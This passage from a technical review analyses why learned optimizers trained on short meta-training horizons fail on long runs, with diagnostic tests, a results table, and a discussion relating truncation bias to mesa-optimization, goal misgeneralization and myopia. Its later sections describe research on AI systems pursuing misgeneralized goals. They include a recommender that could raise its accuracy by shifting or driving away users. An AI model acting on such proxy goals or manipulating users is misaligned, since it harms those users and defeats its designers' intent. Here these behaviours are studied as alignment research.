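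On a 16-by-16 grid, removing the component lowered the average by 0.36 and 0.25 after the same changes, and by 0.90 when nothing changed. The component therefore seems essential for learning the larger task at all, so it is hard to tell whether it also slows adaptation there.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 with partners that are also learning and compares it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The learning rates and entropy coefficients were tuned on two tasks in a search of 432 runs. In separate confirmation runs, the selected settings raised Disco103's average score by only 0.001 and 0.016, neither distinguishable from zero. MAPPO gained 0.06 and 0.12, although the second gain was also uncertain. The paper concludes that Disco103's distinctive behaviour with adapting partners comes from the discovered rule rather than poor settings.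 The search tried only three values of each setting, but if the conclusion holds, users can't easily remove behaviour that the outer loop has built into the rule by tuning these settings.

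## How the cases differ and how to locate the gap

A learned rule can do well early in a run and badly later for four reasons, all of which can produce the same loss curve. The outer loop may have used the wrong objective, followed a wrong gradient, or searched badly for the minimum of a sound objective. The rule may also work within the run length it was trained on but fail beyond it.

### Where each case loses the intended result

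The table groups the cases from earlier sections by the fault that best fits the evidence. "Strong" means the experiment isolated the suspected cause, "moderate" means something else may have contributed, and "weak" means several things changed at once. Lengths are in training steps, or in agent updates for reinforcement learning. A dash marks a length that does not affect the diagnosis.

| Case | T | H | K | Observed behaviour | Evidence for the cause | Repair shown |
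|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Objective scored* | | | | | | |
| Offline MNIST schedule | 20,000 | 100 to 20,000 | Same as H | Short H makes the rate decay too fast | Strong: exact gradients, good outer search | Longer H |
| Online rate tuning | 50,000 | 5 | 5 | Rate collapses | Strong: exact gradients, same result from many starts | None |
| Recurrent optimizer, MNIST | 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 20 | More meta-training harms long runs | Moderate: same network, but K is short too | Curriculum, imitation |
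| Gridworld exploration | Full run | 1 to 8 | Same as H | Exploration stops | Moderate: distant target helps, longer backpropagation does not | Bootstrapped target |
| Learned discount, toy task | – | – | – | Agent stays short-sighted | Strong: values at the right discount fix it | Correct outer values |
| *Gradient estimate* | | | | | | |
| Adam's rate, MNIST | 10,000 | 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Short K lowers the rate | Strong: only K varied | Longer K |
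| Influence balancing | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 or 10 | θ moves away from the answer | Strong: exact gradient known | PES, corrected random cuts |
| MNIST schedule, truncated ES | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 or 100 | Search settles in a poor region | Strong: PES succeeds on the same objective | PES |
| Bandit learning rates | 29 | 29 | 29 | Rates leave the optimum | Strong: sampling correction restores it | Correction, with more noise |
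| Reinforcement-learning rule with a clock | Lifetime | Lifetime | Short | Schedule ignores run length | Moderate: repair also changed smoothing and scoring | Evolution over lifetimes |
| *Outer search* | | | | | | |
| 2019 learned optimizer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Results vary between seeds | Moderate: gradient variance explodes | Combined estimator, growing K |
| Learned optimizer, 500 PES segments | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | PES does poorly | Moderate: ES-Single succeeds but smooths differently | ES-Single |
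| Snake | Full run | 10 | 10 | No better than one update | Moderate: 23.5 times the noise | Mixed look-aheads |
| *Use beyond the trained length* | | | | | | |
| 197-parameter optimizer | Almost 200,000 | 2,000 | – | Diverges after step 2,000 | Moderate: same task, but the repair made several changes | STAR |
| VeLO with its clock past the end | 20,000 | Up to 200,000 | Same as H | Often the worst final loss | Strong: only the clock input differed | Restated run length |
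| Per-weight optimizer, width 1,024 | 25,000 | 1,000 | – | Stalls or diverges | Moderate: μP helps at the same H | μP, three widths |
| Small optimizer, ViT-B/16 | 50,000 | 100 to 2,000 | 50 | 32% accuracy | Weak: task, size and length all changed | ELO |

Most of the strong evidence comes from problems with a few outer parameters, where researchers could find the best values independently and compare the outer loop's result with them. Nobody knows the best θ for a learned optimizer, and most tests require meta-training the optimizer again, so researchers have usually changed several things at once.

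The first and last groups overlap, because a rule that runs past H was not scored on those later steps. Training the network with the learned optimizer for H steps and then finishing the run with Adam can help separate them. If the result is about as good as using Adam throughout, the first H steps did no lasting harm, and the problem is in the learned rule's later updates.

### Five measurements

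The most direct test of the objective is to repeat meta-training at several values of H, with the same task and estimator, and run each result for T steps. If a longer H lowers the loss at T, the shorter objective was causing the higher loss. Wu and colleagues used this design offline. It depends on a good outer search at every H. Mapping the meta-objective, as they did, is impossible with a thousand parameters, but searches from different random starts should at least reach similar scores at H.

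Longer runs can make the search harder. Huang and colleagues tried maximum lengths of 10,000 and 30,000 steps for their curriculum baseline, and 10,000 was more stable and gave better results on large tasks. So even if results stop improving at some horizon H, later steps may still matter.

A check that takes less compute is to save θ at intervals during a single meta-training run and test each saved version at both H and T. If the loss at H keeps falling while the loss at T rises, the two objectives conflict. If both are still falling, the outer search may just need more time.

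The second measurement compares the truncated meta-gradient $\hat g_K$ with the full one, $g$, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\phi=\frac{\hat g_K\cdot g}{\|\hat g_K\|\,\|g\|}.$$

A cosine near 1 means that truncation hardly changes the gradient's direction. If the cosine is negative, a small step along $-\hat g_K$ makes the full score worse. Vuorio and colleagues measured both the cosine and the distance between the two gradients in their bandit problem, since truncation changes a gradient's length as well as its direction. The two measures gave similar results.

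Noise also lowers the cosine. If an unbiased estimate has variance $v\|g\|^2$, its cosine with $g$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{1+v}$. For full-run ES with 1,000 parameters, one pair of perturbations has $v\approx1{,}001$, so the cosine is about 0.03 even without bias. Averaging 10,000 pairs raises it to about 0.95. The comparison should cover several values of θ, because near an optimum the full gradient is almost zero and its direction is not very informative.

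The next test changes the estimator and keeps the objective the same. Vicol and colleagues compared truncated ES, PES and full-episode ES when training a policy for a simulated swimming robot. Truncated ES failed, while PES matched full-episode ES across six random seeds. The test needs full-episode ES because PES can also fail through noise. All the methods must score the same steps and smooth the objective to a similar degree, and each needs its own tuned outer learning rate. If the new estimator improves the loss at H but not at T, truncation did harm the outer search, but the objective may also be too short.

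The fourth measurement extends the run without changing the task or the model. If the loss starts rising soon after H, the learned rule probably fails on states or inputs that meta-training did not cover. If the loss keeps falling but slowly, the cause is harder to identify, because the step size may have become too small. The rule can contain a decay schedule even if it has no explicit learning rate. Wu and colleagues give the example of Adagrad, whose steps shrink as it accumulates squared gradients. Logging the size of the updates would reveal such a schedule.

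The step number is worth testing separately. The small optimizer in Huang and colleagues' experiments receives it as eleven inputs of the form $\tanh(n/\tau-1)$, with $\tau$ from 1 to 100,000. For $\tau=10{,}000$, the input only rises from −0.76 to −0.66 over the 2,000 steps of standard meta-training, but by step 50,000 it is 0.999. Holding all eleven inputs at their step-2,000 values would show whether they cause a late failure. Removing them permanently may barely reduce performance, since the learned optimizer that Metz and colleagues trained in 2019 did almost as well without the step number.

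The learning-rate schedule and overfitting can both confound a length test, even on the same task. Stretching a cosine schedule over a longer run changes the learning rate at almost every step, including the first H. Overfitting can make validation results worse while the optimizer is still reducing training loss. In the 50,000-step ImageNet test of Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues found that every optimizer began to overfit at about 66% test accuracy, so training loss is the better measure for this test.

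Finally, an evaluation should include the loss at the end of the run as well as the average, because the average can hide late changes. If the loss is 0.1 higher throughout the last 500 of 10,000 steps, the average is only 0.005 higher. But an average-loss objective doesn't necessarily lead to a poor final loss. Celo2, meta-trained on average loss, reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO was meta-trained on final loss and the two optimizers differ in many other ways. The evaluation should average the late loss over a short window to reduce batch noise, and note whether the learning rate had already decayed. Whether the loss is measured on training or test data also matters, for reasons unrelated to the horizon. When Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on training loss, it reduced that loss quickly but did poorly on test loss.

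### A constructed diagnosis

Suppose that an outer loop produces a learned optimizer from runs of $H=1{,}000$ steps, using truncated ES with $K=50$. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. On the task used in meta-training, its loss after 1,000 steps is 0.60, compared with 0.70 for Adam. After 10,000 steps it is 0.50, compared with 0.35 for Adam. Losses vary by about 0.02 between seeds. Optimizers A and B both fit this description, but the five measurements differ:

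| Measurement | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 10,000 after meta-training with H = 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Cosine between truncated and full meta-gradients at H = 1,000 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| Loss at step 10,000 after meta-training with PES, H = 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Original optimizer after step 1,000 | Loss falls to 0.42 by step 1,500, then rises to 0.50 | Loss falls slowly to 0.50 |
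| Average loss of original optimizer over 10,000 steps (Adam: 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Optimizer A has a sound gradient but fails on steps that meta-training never reached. It needs longer meta-training runs, or runs that resume from stored late states. Before trying either, its designers could hold the step-number inputs at their values for step 1,000. If this stops the loss from rising, they may not need to retrain. PES would help very little. Comparing average losses would not have revealed the problem, because A ties with Adam on that measure.

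With optimizer B, the outer loop followed a wrong gradient even for the 1,000-step objective. PES fixes this with the same short runs, and it should also improve the loss at step 1,000. Longer runs alone do not help because the gradient still omits any effect that crosses a 50-step boundary.

Each change alone might leave the loss near 0.50, while both together reduce it to 0.28. This can happen when a good final result requires accepting a higher loss early in the run. Short runs end before the benefit appears, and truncated gradients in long runs omit the early steps' effect on the later loss. Testing one change at a time would then wrongly rule out both causes, so the designers should also test PES with $H=10{,}000$.

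### What to report about run length

Evaluation methods for learned optimizers handle differences between tasks better than differences in run length. *Celo* argues that loss curves on selected tasks are a poor basis for comparing optimizers, because loss scales differ between tasks and occasional unstable runs can distort an average. Measuring the speedup to a target loss avoids the scale problem but requires a carefully chosen target for every task. The paper instead adopts outlier-robust aggregate scores from reinforcement learning.

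These scores are useful for ranking optimizers across many tasks. But their robustness to outliers is partly a drawback when testing long runs, because a few diverging runs may be what the test is meant to detect. An evaluation should therefore report the number of diverging runs separately. It should also give results at several run lengths, since a single score at 1,000 steps would rank the hypothetical optimizer above Adam.

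The final loss needs to be measured even when the learned schedule looks plausible. *Celo* reports that its learned schedules adapt to training lengths not seen in meta-training, yet the optimizer still failed on large tasks.

The length of the tuning runs also matters. Unless they stated otherwise, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimizer except VeLO, which is self-tuning, and chose the one with the best final performance. This protocol is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but it means that Celo2's long-run results depend partly on a learning rate chosen on full-length runs.

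Baselines need the same care. Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW to reach their best validation accuracy, so using one fixed setting for both would have favoured one optimizer over the other.

Two versions of the ELO results show how much a baseline can matter. In the figures given earlier, ELO improved Celo2 by 2.25 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 1.36 on ViT-B/16. In a version that averages three seeds, the gains are 0.35 and 0.56 points. They are smaller mainly because the baseline, standard Celo2, scores 1.72 and 0.89 points higher in the second version, while ELO's own accuracy hardly changes. The versions also use different rules for choosing which state ELO stores, but that cannot affect the baseline.

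A useful report of a claim about long runs would give the distribution of run lengths in meta-training, the segment length, and the latest step any run reached, including resumed runs. It would then give results for at least one meta-training task at H and several multiples of H, with the model unchanged, before moving to larger models and new data.

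## Mesa-objective mismatch, outer misspecification or optimization error

Measurements can show where an outer loop went wrong, but they don't determine what kind of failure it was. Suppose a learned optimizer does well for 1,000 steps and badly for the next 9,000. Alignment researchers might attribute this to a mismatched internal goal, a badly written objective, a goal that failed to generalize or a loss of competence. Each label applies only under certain conditions, and some labels rule out others.

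### What the definitions require

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets the requirement of Hubinger and colleagues that an optimizer search internally, using an explicit objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a good design took place in its designer's head. If training produces a model that does run such a search, the model is a mesa-optimizer, and one search sits inside another:

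$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, $O_{\text{base}}$ is the base objective, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the mesa-objective. Training scores only the policy, so it cannot directly select for a particular mesa-objective.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The model may optimize a proxy, such as reaching red objects instead of doors when every door in training was red. It may only be able to represent the base objective approximately. Or it may have the wrong objective but behave well because of some limitation. In one of their examples, a model knows only a simple, harmless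 strategy until it has run long enough to find a more complicated one.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) separates these problems further. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, would have the goals people intend. A model has objective robustness if the goal its behaviour suggests stays aligned with the base objective outside training. It has capability robustness if it still performs well on that goal there. Inner alignment is narrower and applies only to mesa-optimizers.

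Work on goal misgeneralization drops the requirement that the learned system run an internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Their formal definition compares how well such behaviour is explained by a mixture of agents that each optimize some reward and by a mixture of "devices" that each follow a fixed policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low but the mixture of agents explains the behaviour better.

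*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It describes cases where the training feedback is correct and the model remains capable of the intended task in a new setting, but behaves as if it had a different goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. In one example, an agent learned to follow an expert to a series of coloured spheres. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collected penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is only a loss of competence.

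Metz and colleagues and Vicol and colleagues analysed truncation bias in learned optimizers, but did not classify it as mesa-objective mismatch, outer misspecification or optimization error. Any such classification therefore has to be argued from the definitions.

### When the objective penalizes the right behaviour

Short-horizon bias looks like outer misspecification, because Wu and colleagues' outer loop optimized its short-run objective well. Training better on $L_{100}$ would not have produced a schedule suited to 20,000 steps.

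One could object that nobody intended $L_{100}$ as the objective. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers hoped that settings learned on short runs would generalize to much longer ones. On this view, the objective was always the loss at the end of a run, and 100 steps was only the length of the training examples. Hubinger's definition doesn't determine which description is right. It assumes optimal performance on everything the model ever encounters, so "the loss at step 100" doesn't meet the definition, while "the loss when the run ends" may.

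A better way to decide is to check how the intended rule would have scored in training. Shah and colleagues explain that misgeneralization can occur when two parameter settings both do well in training but differ in the test. In the two-direction bowl, the greedy schedule has a lower loss after 10 steps than the plateau schedule. Ten-step training therefore selects against the plateau schedule, even though it is better at step 250, and more ten-step runs would only make that selection more reliable.

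An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the other possibility. An agent in a gridworld received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

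The short episodes did not determine whether the agent would learn the right behaviour, but they did not penalize it either, because switching to apples once the monsters were gone would not have reduced the agent's reward in training. The fix depends on whether training penalizes the right behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved their agent's behaviour, and going to the coin was also right in the other 98%. But if an outer loop fits one learning-rate schedule to a mixture of run lengths, the short runs still favour fast decay. A few long runs would help much more if the rule also received the run length and could respond to it.

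Even a misspecified objective can be useful. Alex Turner, in an essay summarized in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), argues against writing down exactly what people want and then making an AI care only about that, because each stage adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Celo2 supports a modest version of this point, since its learned rule kept working far beyond the steps its meta-objective covered, with a step-size schedule supplied by engineers. A mismatch between $L_H$ and $L_T$ matters only to the extent that it changes which rule the outer loop selects.

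### A wrong gradient for the right objective

Truncated gradients can fail even when $H=T$, as they did in the bowl. The written objective is correct in that case, so the failure is an optimization error. A faulty gradient can't make the objective outer misaligned, because Hubinger's test of outer alignment assumes perfect training.

However, Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using" to select among systems. Truncation is part of the program that selects, so the criterion in use may differ from the stated one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) further support this objection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where they argue that a performance metric specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means. On this view, truncation would be a specification error made in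 code.

This redescription works with a single outer parameter, but with several, a truncated gradient may not be the gradient of any objective, so there may be nothing to call the base objective. The same reasoning would also mean that no failure is ever an optimization error, since a search that gets stuck in a poor local minimum could count as a perfect search for that minimum.

The objection is right that truncation bias is systematic, not random. But persistent evolution strategies correct it without changing the objective, which suggests that the objective isn't the source of the bias.

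### Competence after the horizon

A learned optimizer that diverges soon after step $H$ has usually just lost competence. It behaves like the agent with the upside-down view, since a rising loss serves no obvious goal.

VeLO's upward drift past its stated run length is a less clear case, because restating the length often gave the best continuation without retraining. VeLO had therefore kept much of its capability under Shah and colleagues' provisional definition. But they also look for another non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible, and a slow upward drift doesn't suggest one.

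Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, could arise if two learned rules were equally good over the first 1,000 steps, so the meta-objective couldn't separate them. Suppose that beyond that horizon, one rule takes small steps that give the lowest loss at the next step, while the other allows more noise and makes lasting progress. If the outer loop happens to pick the first, the training signal was correct over the steps it covered, but the rule remains good at the wrong task, lowering the next step's loss.

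The claim that this rule "pursues short-term loss" is testable, but a falling loss isn't enough to support it, since every working optimizer reduces the loss step by step. Starting from the weights at step 5,000, researchers could compare the rule's next few steps with the largest short-term reduction available, then measure how much those steps worsen the loss over the next 1,000. A rule that comes close to the short-term optimum but worsens the later loss has an identifiable goal, whereas one that does poorly on both measures is working badly. An ordinary loss curve can't distinguish them, because the loss may level off in both cases.

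The distinction affects which repairs are likely to work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a world model and a learned reward, and notes that a better world model would reduce incompetent behaviour but could make the system pursue a wrong reward more effectively. Similarly, stabilizing an optimizer's updates can stop it from diverging, but would not correct a greedy update rule.

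Several faults can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes for misspecified and misgeneralized goals. For example, an optimizer meta-trained with truncated gradients on short runs and then used on long ones could have a misspecified objective, a wrong gradient and unfamiliar inputs.

### Does a learned optimizer have a mesa-objective?

The learning-rate schedules are too simple to have a mesa-objective. Wu and colleagues' offline schedule is a formula with two parameters and performs no search. The small per-weight optimizer has more parameters, but it also computes each update directly from its inputs, without comparing alternatives.

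Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search possible weights for ones that improve an objective. The complete training procedure, meaning a learned optimizer together with the program that computes its gradients, qualifies in the same way. But its objective is the inner training loss, which engineers choose and can replace for the next task, whereas a mesa-objective is one that the programmers did not specify directly. The inner loss is also the same whether the outer loop scored 100 steps or 20,000, so it can't explain why those horizons produce different update rules.

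Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, looked inside such rules. They trained recurrent networks as optimizers on four kinds of problem: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a small network separating two crescents of points, and a convolutional network on MNIST. The network processed each weight separately and received only that weight's gradient. With $s_k$ for its internal state and $r$ for the learned vector that reads out the update, it works as follows:

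$$s_{k+1}=F(s_k,g_k),\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k+r^\top s_{k+1}.$$

The meta-objective was the average training loss. By that measure, the learned optimizers beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam on all four problems, even though each of those three optimizers was tuned over 2,500 random combinations of settings.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first held the optimizer's state fixed, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting update. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping flattens its ends. The learned optimizers' plots showed both the shift and the flattened ends.

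They then searched for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in while the gradient is zero. The optimizers settled towards such points, often a single one. Close to a fixed point, the network is approximately linear, and its state splits into independent components that each follow

$$v_j\leftarrow\beta_j v_j+\alpha_j g+\text{constant}.$$

This is momentum, with $\beta_j$ setting how slowly past gradients fade. On the curved valley, a single component accounted for most of the optimizer's behavior. In some of the optimizers, its $\beta$ exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum value, and the optimizer's performance exactly matched that of momentum with that value. The study also found that the optimizers had learned learning-rate schedules and ways of adapting the rate to the problem.

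None of these mechanisms searches over future outcomes. Momentum summarizes past gradients and does not forecast later losses. A rule built from such parts can be short-sighted without containing a short-sighted goal, because the outer loop set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to poor values. The linear regression results fit this account. Hand-tuned momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run, while the learned optimizer had the lower average loss because it was faster early on. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute this to the meta-objective, since high early losses dominate an average.

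The study can't rule out mesa-objectives in all learned optimizers. Each of its networks learned a single kind of problem and received only one weight's gradient at a time, so it had little information to plan with. VeLO's recurrent network receives more information. Hubinger and colleagues allow that a system designed to optimize another system could also develop its own mesa-objective. However, the existing systems they consider closest to mesa-optimization are networks that appear to learn new reinforcement-learning tasks in their internal state, without any change to their weights.

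### What behaviour can reveal

A behavioural objective is easier to study because it requires no access to the system's internals. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, would recover. By this definition even a brick has a trivial objective, to do whatever it does, so the idea is useful only when a simple objective predicts behaviour in new situations.

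Often several objectives fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues express the inference as

$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the initial probability of objective $R$ and $\tau$ is the observed behaviour. If two objectives predict the same behaviour, observing it doesn't change their relative probability. The game agent's behaviour, for instance, fitted both "move right" and "move towards a tall wall", and it took further experiments to favour the first.

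A learned optimizer's horizon is ambiguous in the same way. On a one-dimensional noisy quadratic, the greedy schedule is optimal for every run length, so a rule that optimizes only the next step behaves identically to one that optimizes the whole run. A test of the horizon therefore needs a problem on which the two rules conflict, such as a noisy quadratic whose curvature differs across directions. Even then, the test would only show which horizon best predicts the optimizer's updates on similar problems, not whether the optimizer represents a horizon internally.

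### Outer loops that make myopic learners look ahead

Krueger and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which learners were meant to ignore the future but an outer loop made them take it into account. Their motivating example is a news recommender that should predict what readers will click, but could also raise its accuracy by changing readers' interests or driving unpredictable readers away. A learner that considers only the current prediction has no incentive to do this.

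Their simplest reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The inner learner had a discount factor of zero, so it should always defect. Without an outer loop, it almost always defected.

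Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, they ranked the learners by their reward at the last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed the learning rates. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and shorter intervals both made this more common, since selection had more candidates and happened more often.

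Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, where the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploits the correlation between present and past behaviour, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated before. A consistent cooperator receives a reward of 0 at every step and a consistent defector receives −0.5, so selecting on a single step's reward can favour the cooperator, even though defecting at that step would always have given a higher reward.

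Two control experiments separated this correlation from the longer horizon. The first replaced population-based training with a standard policy-gradient method that maximized the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, since over two steps, cooperating on the first raises the total reward by 0.5. The second control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, again with a discount factor of zero. Of 30 agents given a cooperative initial state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, 10 mostly cooperated. Without this starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

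A supervised test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random targets that both averaged zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the noise from the other at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the next error by the variance of that noise. Learners trained the ordinary way did not make these predictions, while those trained with population-based training often did.

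Rotating the learners among copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in both tests, because a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier actions. Some cooperation remained, up to 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. The fix failed in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training raised accuracy faster there but also changed the users more. When compared at equal accuracy, it changed them more only above 60% accuracy. The simulation had these effects on users built in, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify them, but not how large they are on real platforms.

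A short inner horizon therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. The result doesn't carry over directly to learned optimizers, because population-based training copies the learners' weights and so selects for their behaviour, while meta-training usually keeps only $\theta$. It still shows that a system's effective horizon depends on everything that persists between outer updates, as well as on the number of steps scored.

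Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it even with unlimited capacity and training. Truncated backpropagation similarly hides the incentive to take larger early steps. The recommender's designers would want such an incentive to stay hidden, but a learned optimizer's designers would not.

### Two meanings of myopia

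In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) connects these cases through what he calls very rough intuitions. He notes that Hubinger's "myopia" and another researcher's "stop-gradients" seem to refer to the same phenomenon, which he thinks of as "directionality": a system optimizes through some of its effects and treats others as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, each player picks the best strategy given the others' strategies, without counting how its own strategy shaped their choices. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant during differentiation, as truncated backpropagation does at each segment boundary.

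The pairs used earlier for truncation make the idea more precise. Let $M_{st}$ be the effect of the learning rate at step $s$ on the loss at step $t$, and let $f_{st}$ be the share of that effect that the outer loop counts:

$$\hat g=\sum_{s\le t} f_{st}\,M_{st}.$$

With a short horizon, $f_{st}$ is 1 for every $t$ up to $H$ and 0 afterwards. Because $f_{st}$ depends only on when the loss occurs, $\hat g$ is the exact gradient of a real objective, the sum of the first $H$ losses. With truncation, $f_{st}$ is 1 only if $s$ and $t$ fall in the same segment. If a segment ends at step 50, the loss at step 51 counts for the learning rate at step 51 but not for the rate at step 50. Reweighting the losses alone cannot produce this pattern.

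"Myopia" can therefore mean either a short-sighted objective or missing credit for some effects of an action.
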